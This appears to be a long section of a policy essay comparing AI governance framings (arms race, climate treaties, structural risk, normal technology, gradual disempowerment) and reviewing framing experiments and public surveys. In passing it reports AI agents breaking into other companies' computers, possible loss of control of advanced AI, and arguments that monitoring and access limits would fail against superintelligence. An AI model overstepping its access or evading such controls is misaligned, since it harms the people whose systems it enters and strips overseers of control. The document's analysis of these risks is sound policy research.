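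If the prize is large, the arms-race models describe the leaders' choices better than the public-good game does. The climate comparison fits better where a developer can show restraint without losing its lead, as with reporting incidents or sharing methods for testing models. It also suits countries that have no hope of leading and mainly want protection from what others build.

The reviews in the Paris Agreement rest on the assumption that governments can discover they are doing too little and correct course five years later. Some harm from AI does build up over time. The UN panel describes a gradual erosion of reliable information, and job losses may also spread slowly enough for governments to measure them and respond. A loss of control over an advanced system, however, could happen between two reviews. Newman lists a sudden leap in AI capability as a difference from climate change. Five-yearly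 reviews may therefore be adequate for misinformation but not for sudden accidents.

### Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

Far fewer parties control advanced AI than control emissions. The National reports that the UN panel found the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Together, the two countries produce a little over 40% of greenhouse gases. Governments can also control AI through chips, whereas coal and oil never gave them a comparable way to control emissions.

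Two governments can negotiate faster than nearly two hundred, and others may follow them. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) discusses the common view that a joint announcement by the United States and China encouraged less willing countries to act in the wider climate talks. An American-Chinese agreement on AI might also encourage other countries to act, and they would have much less left to do than they do on climate.

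But fewer parties also means that fewer make the sacrifice. Suppose two of the ten parties in the game hold all the dangerous technology, so each has to make the sacrifice of five. A leader that holds back gives up 50 and provides 10 to every party, itself included. If both hold back, each receives 20 and gives up 50, a net loss of 30. The other eight receive 20 each and give up nothing. The world gains 100 overall, yet the two leaders would reject the agreement even if they trusted each other completely. The other eight could change the leaders' minds if each paid a little more than 7.5, with the total split equally between the two.

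If each leader gave up only 5 by holding back, it would still gain overall, even if the other didn't hold back. The number of parties therefore matters less than what they have to give up. Newman thinks AI safety would cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, but he excludes the value of opportunities developers would lose by waiting. For incident reports, outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, those losses are small, and having so few leaders should make agreement much easier than it has been for climate. For a long pause, the losses might be enormous and would fall mainly on the two governments that most want to win.

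Paying those governments to stop would be politically difficult, but other countries have some leverage. Taiwan has chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines they need. If these suppliers acted together, they could penalize countries that refused, as Montreal's members did with their trade ban. However, they would be confronting the world's two most powerful countries, the United States and China, and the United States helps defend them against China.

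## The case for seeing AI as a change in the social environment

AI changes the incentives of people, firms and states, including those that never build or own it. A law firm may stop hiring trainees because software can draft its contracts, and a general may fear a surprise attack because the enemy has better sensors. Other analogies point to policies that treat a technology as an object to win, guard or limit. Climate treaties limit emissions, nuclear treaties limit warheads, and a government that believes it is in a race tries to finish first.

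People who see AI as a change in the social environment argue that when AI changes one party's incentives, that party behaves differently, which changes the situation of others, who adjust in turn. Nobody can win this process, because it has no end, or steer all of it, because it consists of millions of separate decisions. Controlling only the most powerful AI models would leave most of those decisions as they were, so a government would also have to work on the institutions and incentives that guide them.

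The combustion engine led to suburbs, tank warfare, bombers and a large share of the world's carbon emissions, and it would be hard to blame any one person or company for these effects. Engineers could not have prevented suburbs by designing a safer engine. Governments regulated cars, but they also needed driving tests, compulsory insurance and planning laws. The argument therefore supports keeping controls on AI and adding to them.

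The analogy draws on earlier changes in the social environment, such as the spread of print, markets and factories. The evidence comes mainly from the history of institutions and from statistics on how people use AI, which rarely isolate a cause as cleanly as an experiment can.

### Harm without misuse or accident

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe pointed out that discussions of AI risk tended to consider only misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm on purpose, and accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend. This left out *structural risk*, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations among actors, without any single accident or misuse.

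Nuclear deterrence is an example. Suppose a country relies on 20 mobile missile launchers, and a rival must find all of them to attack without fear of retaliation. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of finding all 20 is about one in a million. If AI analysis of satellite images raises the chance for each launcher to 90%, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 12%. At 99%, it is 82%. In practice the searches may not be independent, since a good decoy might fool all of them at once, but the danger could still grow quickly after years of progress that looked harmless.

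The software in this example works as intended, and its owner may have bought it purely for defence. Yet the country with the launchers now has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

In *AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe extends the idea to anything people value. If a company or country can get ahead by giving up some privacy, equality or safety, competition pushes it to do so, and rivals have to follow. He warns that whatever competes best could dominate in the long run, whether or not it is good for anyone.

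Competition doesn't always have this effect. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, so manufacturers advertise their safety. When Ford offered seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, only 2% of buyers took them, so competition gave most customers what they wanted, which was cars without seat belts. Competitive pressure is most dangerous when the harm falls on third parties, because they can't respond by refusing to buy the product. An AI system that could harm only its developer and customers would be much less of a public problem than one that could harm everyone.

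Dafoe also compares controlling AI to the older problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties. Societies have managed this only with a patchwork of solutions that sometimes fail, as in a military coup.

### Models as markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that AI resembles markets and bureaucracies more than it resembles engines. A market price summarises more information about supply and demand than any buyer could gather, and an election result summarises the opinions of millions. A large AI model summarises an enormous body of human writing and pictures, and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

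All such summaries leave things out, which may harm the people who rely on them. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few measures and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the financial crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues point out that AI models are less accurate about rare cases than common ones, so heavy use of them could make culture more uniform. But they think developers could preserve variety by using several models with different perspectives.

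Uniformity can do harm even if every user behaves sensibly. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, and it always gives the same verdict on her, the chance is 20%. No employer has become less accurate, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the change.

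Earlier societies built institutions to limit the damage from such technologies, including editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside each industry had to campaign for these institutions and keep revising them. They expect similar struggles over AI, for example between writers who want to be paid for their work and the few companies that own the models and profit from getting that work cheaply.

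The weakest part of their case is the claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. Developers have since built systems around such models that pursue goals for hours with little supervision, and some of these systems have broken into other companies' computers. But the comparison with institutions doesn't depend on this claim. Dafoe includes corporations in the same family as markets and bureaucracies, and treats them as agents that can escape control. Enron, the American energy company, for example, misrepresented its finances with the help of the accountants who were supposed to check them.

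### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. They point to chatbot companions and to the mental-health problems of some users, which surprised most observers. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted AI's technical progress very well but was mostly wrong about its social effects.

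Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages: developers create a capability, they turn it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to take full advantage of it. Faster progress in the first stage doesn't remove the delays in the others. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

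They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. In law and scientific research, competition can absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, both have to answer twice as many, and neither is more likely to win. This is the kind of structural effect Dafoe describes, although Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why AI's benefits may arrive slowly.

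On this view, AI's harms and benefits come mostly from its use, not its development, so hospitals, employers, courts and regulators can all help shape them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests another assumption in its subtitle, which asks whether AGI might be impossible to develop in an ivory tower. If developers need experience from real offices and hospitals to build AGI, slow adoption would also slow the growth of AI's abilities.

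### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, starts from a similar view but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its premise is that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need humans as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, that reason to serve people disappears.

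Kulveit and colleagues think humans could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system seizing power. Firms that replace their staff with AI cut their costs and take customers from firms that refuse to. People who lose their economic power have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs them has less reason to protect their share of the economy. Making every AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners would still face the same competition.

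Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a good deal of work, including controlling AI systems and deciding what to use them for. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether firms and governments will still need people. Kulveit and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, but they have no historical example of it running to completion, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly all their roles.

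The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of the darker forecast but is less alarmed by it. In Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI only brings forward. Each generation's descendants have changed its values and eventually won most conflicts with it, and he counts AI systems among our descendants. Once AI systems can replace almost all human labour, he expects wages to fall to the cost of running one, well below what a person needs to live on. He suggests that people insure against suddenly losing their jobs.

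But acceleration is itself a serious problem. A country with two hundred years to adapt can replace its institutions gradually over several generations, while one with twenty years has to rely on the officials it already has to replace them. An ordinary insurance company would also go bankrupt if most of its customers lost their jobs at once, so only a government or a very large fund could offer the insurance Hanson recommends.

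| Version | Main comparison | Expected result | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk (Dafoe) | Engines, bureaucracies and other technologies that shifted power | Anything from great prosperity to war or tyranny | Institutions that match the scale of each problem |
| Social technology (Farrell and colleagues) | Print, markets and bureaucracies | Large effects, good and bad, that depend on politics | Modern counterparts of libel law and deposit insurance |
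| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Electricity and the internet | Great changes over decades | Resilience, and help with adopting AI well |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions that no longer need people | Possibly a permanent loss of human influence | Measuring human influence and protecting it |

### A government that no longer needs its workers

Labour and liberal institutions have benefited from the last two centuries of technological change. Dafoe suggests that this may have been because new technologies made them more valuable to economies and armies, and that this effect might not last indefinitely.

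An example with illustrative figures shows how it could end. A government raises 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on wages. (Rich countries typically raise about half their revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages.) Its rulers care only about money. They are considering whether to spend 4 on schools, which would raise wages by 10%, and whether to crack down on unions and protests, which would bring them 5 but lower wages by 20%. AI then takes over much of the economy, so that only 15 of the 100 comes from taxes on wages and most of the rest comes from a few AI companies.

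| Measure | Net gain to the rulers when wages bring in 60 | Net gain when wages bring in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on schools | 0.10 × 60 − 4 = 2 | 0.10 × 15 − 4 = −2.5 |
| Crack down on workers | 5 − 0.20 × 60 = −7 | 5 − 0.20 × 15 = 2 |

At first the rulers pay for the schools and leave the unions alone. Later they stop paying for the schools and crack down on the unions, although their values are the same. The schools stop paying for themselves once wage taxes bring in less than 40, and the crackdown becomes profitable below 25. Workers also have less power to object. A month-long general strike would cost the government 5 in wage taxes at first, but only 1.25 later.

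The result depends on the size of the economy as well as the share of revenue that comes from wages. If AI made revenue ten times as large, the 15% from wages would be 150, and a 20% fall in wages would cost the rulers 30. The crackdown would then be worthwhile only if their gain from it had also grown.

Elections could block the effect entirely, because rulers who need workers' votes have to listen to them however little tax they pay. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but few democratic governments ignore them. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy with good public services, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Many other oil-rich states are autocracies, though political scientists disagree about how far oil is responsible.

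Independent courts, or an army that still needs recruits, would also restrain the rulers. Wide ownership of AI companies could also restrain them, if citizens had real control over their shares. A dividend that the government could cancel at any time would leave citizens as dependent as before.

### What adoption and employment figures reveal

Nobody has observed this mechanism with AI. The available statistics mostly measure how many people and firms use AI, and some suggest effects on jobs.

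The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. But a count of firms shows little about how much of their work has changed, because a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated a department.

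Chatbots have reached individuals faster. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures measure access more than use. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20% had adopted personal computers within three years. But computers cost far more to try, and most of the AI users used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

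Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. But in August 2025 OpenAI began selecting the model automatically, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that within days the share of free users using reasoning models daily had risen from under 1% to 7%. This suggests that at least some barriers to adoption come from product design and that a company can remove them quickly.

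Surveys of doctors can support opposing views of how fast AI is spreading, depending on the question asked. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most doctors used AI, but many uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Their critics cite another study, in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

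The evidence about jobs is newer and more disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They estimated the relative decline at 13% in the first version of their study, a year earlier. They used payroll records and compared workers within the same firms, so the gap isn't simply due to exposed firms doing badly.

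Sceptics note that around the time ChatGPT was released in late 2022, interest rates were rising, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a change in American tax rules had made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within firms doesn't fully rule out these causes, since a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers first. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both studies could be right, because average earnings can hold steady while firms hire fewer beginners.

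If AI is the cause, the gap would be a good example of a structural problem. Each firm saves money by not training beginners and expects to hire experienced people from its competitors later. If they all do this, there will be too few experienced people in ten years, even though no firm has done anything unusual.

### Policies for a changed environment

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a polite email looks the same whether the email will go to a colleague or a victim, so strict limits on the model would mostly hinder honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach to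 restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power and allow one failure to affect everybody.

Resilience requires less international agreement than the treaties discussed in earlier sections, since a government can protect its own hospitals from hackers without China's consent. It works best where a good defence exists. An engineered virus might spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and then even a small chance of stopping the attacker beforehand could be worth more than a better response.

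A slow change also needs monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tests, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. Kulveit and colleagues would also track people's influence directly, for example through the share of national income that goes to workers. The two approaches complement each other, because the leaderboard might warn of a change that tracking influence would detect only after it had begun.

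For institutional reform, Dafoe first asks who bears the side effects of an activity, then whether any existing body covers the right territory and subject, represents the people concerned, and has the expertise and power to act. Self-driving cars do fairly well on this test because road safety agencies already exist, though they would need new ways to test driving software and to deal with hackers who could attack a whole fleet at once.

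Dafoe's example of failure is a digital library, a reform from which almost everyone might have gained. A company was willing to scan old books and make them available free in libraries, but Congress never changed copyright law to allow it. The Justice Department was uncomfortable with a legal settlement that would have given permission to that company alone. Rivalry between great powers is at the other end of Dafoe's scale, because governing it would require stronger institutions than any that now exist.

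Keeping power dispersed is the policy that follows most directly from the wage-tax example. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends open formats, the right to move one's data to a competitor, and oversight of concentrated computing power. These measures would make it easier to leave a dominant company, at little risk to safety. Publishing the weights of the most capable models would disperse power much further, but it would also make them available to criminals. Someone who fears an attack more than a monopoly will therefore want the opposite policy, and the social-environment view gives no general rule for choosing between the two policies.

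Governments can adopt many of these policies even if they disagree about superintelligence. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses. Lawmakers therefore can't fairly cite the argument as a reason to do nothing.

### The dispute over sudden change

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The group expects this process, called recursive self-improvement, to begin within two to ten years. If the group is right, a policy designed for decades of gradual adjustment will fail to account for the most important event.

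The forecasters first object that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but the pace in the forecasters' scenario depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own model for research. This is a strong point, because slow adoption in hospitals is hardly evidence about what happens inside such a company. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

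The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI could learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that the delay came from how much data AI needed, not from a natural limit on learning speed, so better learning methods could remove it. The comparison shows that fast learning is possible, but teenagers start with more than a decade of experience of the physical world, and nobody knows how soon AI will learn as efficiently.

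Persuasion provides a more direct test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits anyone's performance at such tasks and that skilled people with good tools are already close to the limit. The forecasters see no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since each generation of human experts has surpassed the last. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not necessarily against one's interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded, but the result weakens the reasoning behind it.

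Another disagreement concerns uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if further research could reveal that it is zero, and they include catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. They compare this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. They also think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have too little basis to guide policy. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differ by a factor of ten, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not call that risk speculative. It adds that in the early weeks of 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

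The forecasters are right that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety. But COVID is a favorable example for them, because viruses had caused pandemics before and officials had a well-tested theory of how they spread. Superintelligence has no comparable precedent or theory. There is still a case for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as inspections of AI companies, but it does not show how much a government should sacrifice for more demanding ones.

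Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access, even if its aims aren't quite what its developers wanted. The AI Futures Project agrees that this can work for AI of roughly human ability. It compares relying on these measures against superintelligence to relying on a good password against a state intelligence service, since an intelligence agency needs loyal staff as well as good computer security.

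Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they felt Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters, was mostly talking past them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they mainly respond that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, since many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system. A better model can't by itself obtain missing data from the world or persuade a legislature to change the law. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In his 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

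This makes their view conditional, and the two sides are closer than the titles of their work suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until developers achieve "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world will no longer be normal if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the industry. They would not let AI systems control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, and they think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

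Some of their shared forecasts already need checking. They thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight. The first part is plausible because the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to about 63% in September on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard test. They also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model. Some could contain errors, and mathematics, unlike much of science, needs no laboratory, but the release makes the forecast look less likely to hold.

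The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* identifies a more basic gap in the argument. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not resemble those of earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a case, in which every year looks fairly ordinary but the final result has no precedent.

### Responsibility and the moment to act

If harm comes from everyone's incentives, a company can claim that nobody is responsible for it. An AI developer that cuts its safety testing may say that competition left it no choice. The excuse is partly true, but a government can assign a duty without finding anyone at fault. In 1884 Germany made employers pay for insurance against industrial accidents, whether or not they were at fault. Workers no longer had to prove negligence, and employers had a reason to make factories safer. A government could similarly make the companies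 that profit from replacing entry-level staff pay part of the cost of training. It would first need to identify those companies, which is harder than counting injuries.

Gradual change also gives governments no obvious moment to act, since no single month's employment figures demand a response. Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI has moved from ordinary technological change to something more radical:

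- progress departs sharply from established trends;
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can contain it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress;
- labour markets, schools and courts have months to adapt instead of years.

These are sensible things to watch, but officials can't use them to settle an argument without numbers. A government could set a threshold for each and an automatic response to crossing it. In the wage-tax example, a law might require a vote on new protections for workers when wage taxes supplied less than 50% of revenue. A threshold of 20% would be useless, because by then the rulers would already gain from ignoring the law.

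The arrival of strong AGI, the agreed sign that the normal-technology view has failed, has the same problem. By the time everyone accepted that it had arrived, workers might have lost much of the bargaining power they need to protect themselves. Norway had its democratic institutions in place before the oil money came. On this view, even a change that takes thirty years can have an early deadline, because people have to secure their protections while firms and governments still need people.

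## Experiments and surveys on how the comparison itself changes choices

Comparing AI development to an arms race could help start one, because a country can start racing when it believes its rival already has. Sociologists call this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. In the same way, a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat talk of an AI race as a danger separate from an actual race. They warn that such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and look for other ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

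Talk of a race might lead voters to support military spending and oppose regulation, officials to refuse to negotiate, and developers to skip safety tests because they expect their competitors to do the same. A few dozen officials and executives could start a race without the public's help, but most of the experiments have studied students and members of the public.

### The name of a game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had pairs of Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Wall Street Game" with some pairs and the "Community Game" with others, but kept the payoffs the same. About a third of players cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Dormitory staff had nominated the players as especially likely to cooperate or defect, but these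 nominations barely predicted who cooperated.

In *Social framing effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues investigated why a game's name affects cooperation. They also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at once. The difference vanished when only one player had a choice to make, and when the players moved in turn. The friendlier name seems to have changed what players expected of each other. If it had simply made them want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too.

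A self-fulfilling race could work the same way. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer's best choice depended on what it expected its rival to do. It would hold back if it expected its rival to act like players in the Community Game, and race if it expected its rival to act like players in the Wall Street Game. The name would make no difference to a purely self-interested developer in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always the better choice.

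The students knew little about their partners, so even a name was useful information. Governments and AI companies know much more about their rivals, which probably weakens the effect. Inspections might weaken it further, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less need to guess.

### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether a metaphor for crime changes the policies people propose. They gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some versions called crime a beast and others called it a virus, but the statistics were the same. In one experiment, 71% of those who read the beast version proposed tougher law enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read the virus version. Most participants attributed their proposals to the statistics, and few thought the metaphor had influenced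 them.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers reported four follow-up experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version with no metaphor, and in two experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found no difference between describing crime as a beast and describing it as a virus. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

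Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had changed since their first experiments, so the original answer options no longer measured the metaphor's effect properly. They found the effect again with updated options. They may be right, but an effect that depends on which answers people can choose from is weak evidence that a single word could change a country's AI policy.

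### Messages about AI

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested longer messages. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

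Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed people's views, reducing agreement with investing more in military AI by roughly a quarter. None of the articles much changed support for cooperation with China, and many people wanted both cooperation and military investment. GovAI concludes that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-off between the two.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of the arms-race comparison, because the people who read no article had also heard that a race was beginning. But it does show that the comparison doesn't always make people want to race. Someone who hears "arms race" may think of winning it or of the war it could cause, and the argument presented with the comparison can affect which one they think of.

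Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans several pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets used human-like language, such as a remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other half made the same points in mechanical terms. On most questions, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions.

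Another 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

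Hou and colleagues did not include these extracts to test the nuclear comparison, and no participants read a version without it. The warnings as a whole probably changed people's minds, rather than any one comparison in them. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change in views on that topic. The change in views about society is better evidence because they asked the same question both times.

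Learning facts about misuse can also change opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which 38% of people who had learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who had not. People who want the public to take AI's dangers seriously may therefore achieve more by describing what AI can do than by looking for a better metaphor.

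All these experiments measured opinions soon after people read something. Years of hearing about a race might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing the word.

### Believing in a race and wanting rules

Surveys can show whether people who have heard about an AI race for years support the policies that usually go with it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in June and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Many were unsure which country leads, but those who named one were three times as likely to name China as the United States.

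American leadership in AI was important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. President Trump often speaks of a race for global dominance, so Republicans may be following him, but they may also have wanted American dominance before he applied the idea to AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who knew AI applications better attached more importance to American leadership. People who use AI may value it more, but they may also read more about a race.

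Americans believe that leadership in AI matters, but in an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar preferences in seven countries. It used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between imaginary policies that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones.

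If companies have used talk of a race to turn the public against regulation, they have not had much success. The public might want even stricter rules without such talk, and people may be less willing to fall behind China in practice than they are in a survey. But these surveys don't support a government's claim that voters would never accept restraint.

### The comparisons people choose for themselves

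Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for their own metaphors by having them complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the population by age, sex, education and ethnicity. After removing answers that seemed to be written with AI, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar answers, then refined the groups by hand into 20 types.

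The most common types of metaphor were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). About 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5%, or 57 people, compared it to a thief. Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. The metaphors also came to suggest more warmth but slightly less competence, as comparisons with friends and teachers became more common relative to comparisons with computers and search engines.

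People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor explained another 3%, and the warmth, competence and humanity it suggested explained a further 6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

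Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the metaphors caused the trust. A person whose drawings an AI company used without permission might call AI a thief and distrust it for the same reason. People also answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their answers about trust.

None of the 20 types is an arms race, a treaty or a change in the social environment, partly because the question was about how AI *works*, which invites comparisons with machines and minds. A question about how countries should deal with AI might have produced more comparisons with arms races and bombs. People can hold both kinds of comparison at once. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant may still want their country to have the best one.

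### Finding frames in policy debate

Political speeches use metaphors of races and wars, but researchers have often sorted such metaphors into their own categories, which makes studies hard to compare. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard list of 49 frames. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into groups, then checked the groups against 82 studies of political language.

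A researcher using the list looks for figurative language and groups words that belong to the same story. "Front lines", "invasion" and "adversary" suggest a war, while "sprint", "outpace" and "fast-track" suggest a race. War implies an enemy whose gain is one's own loss, whereas a race has rules and a finishing line, and runners can compete without wanting to hurt each other. Stone treats "arms race" as a blend of the two, which helps explain why people who use the phrase can disagree about whether it refers to competition between companies or preparation for war.

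The method requires judgement. One of Stone's examples of war language is "Deploying AI Safety", but software engineers routinely say "deploy" without meaning anything military. Someone who counted every such word would find war language in almost any document about software. Stone has not yet tested whether different researchers would classify the same text in the same way, and he used only English-language studies.

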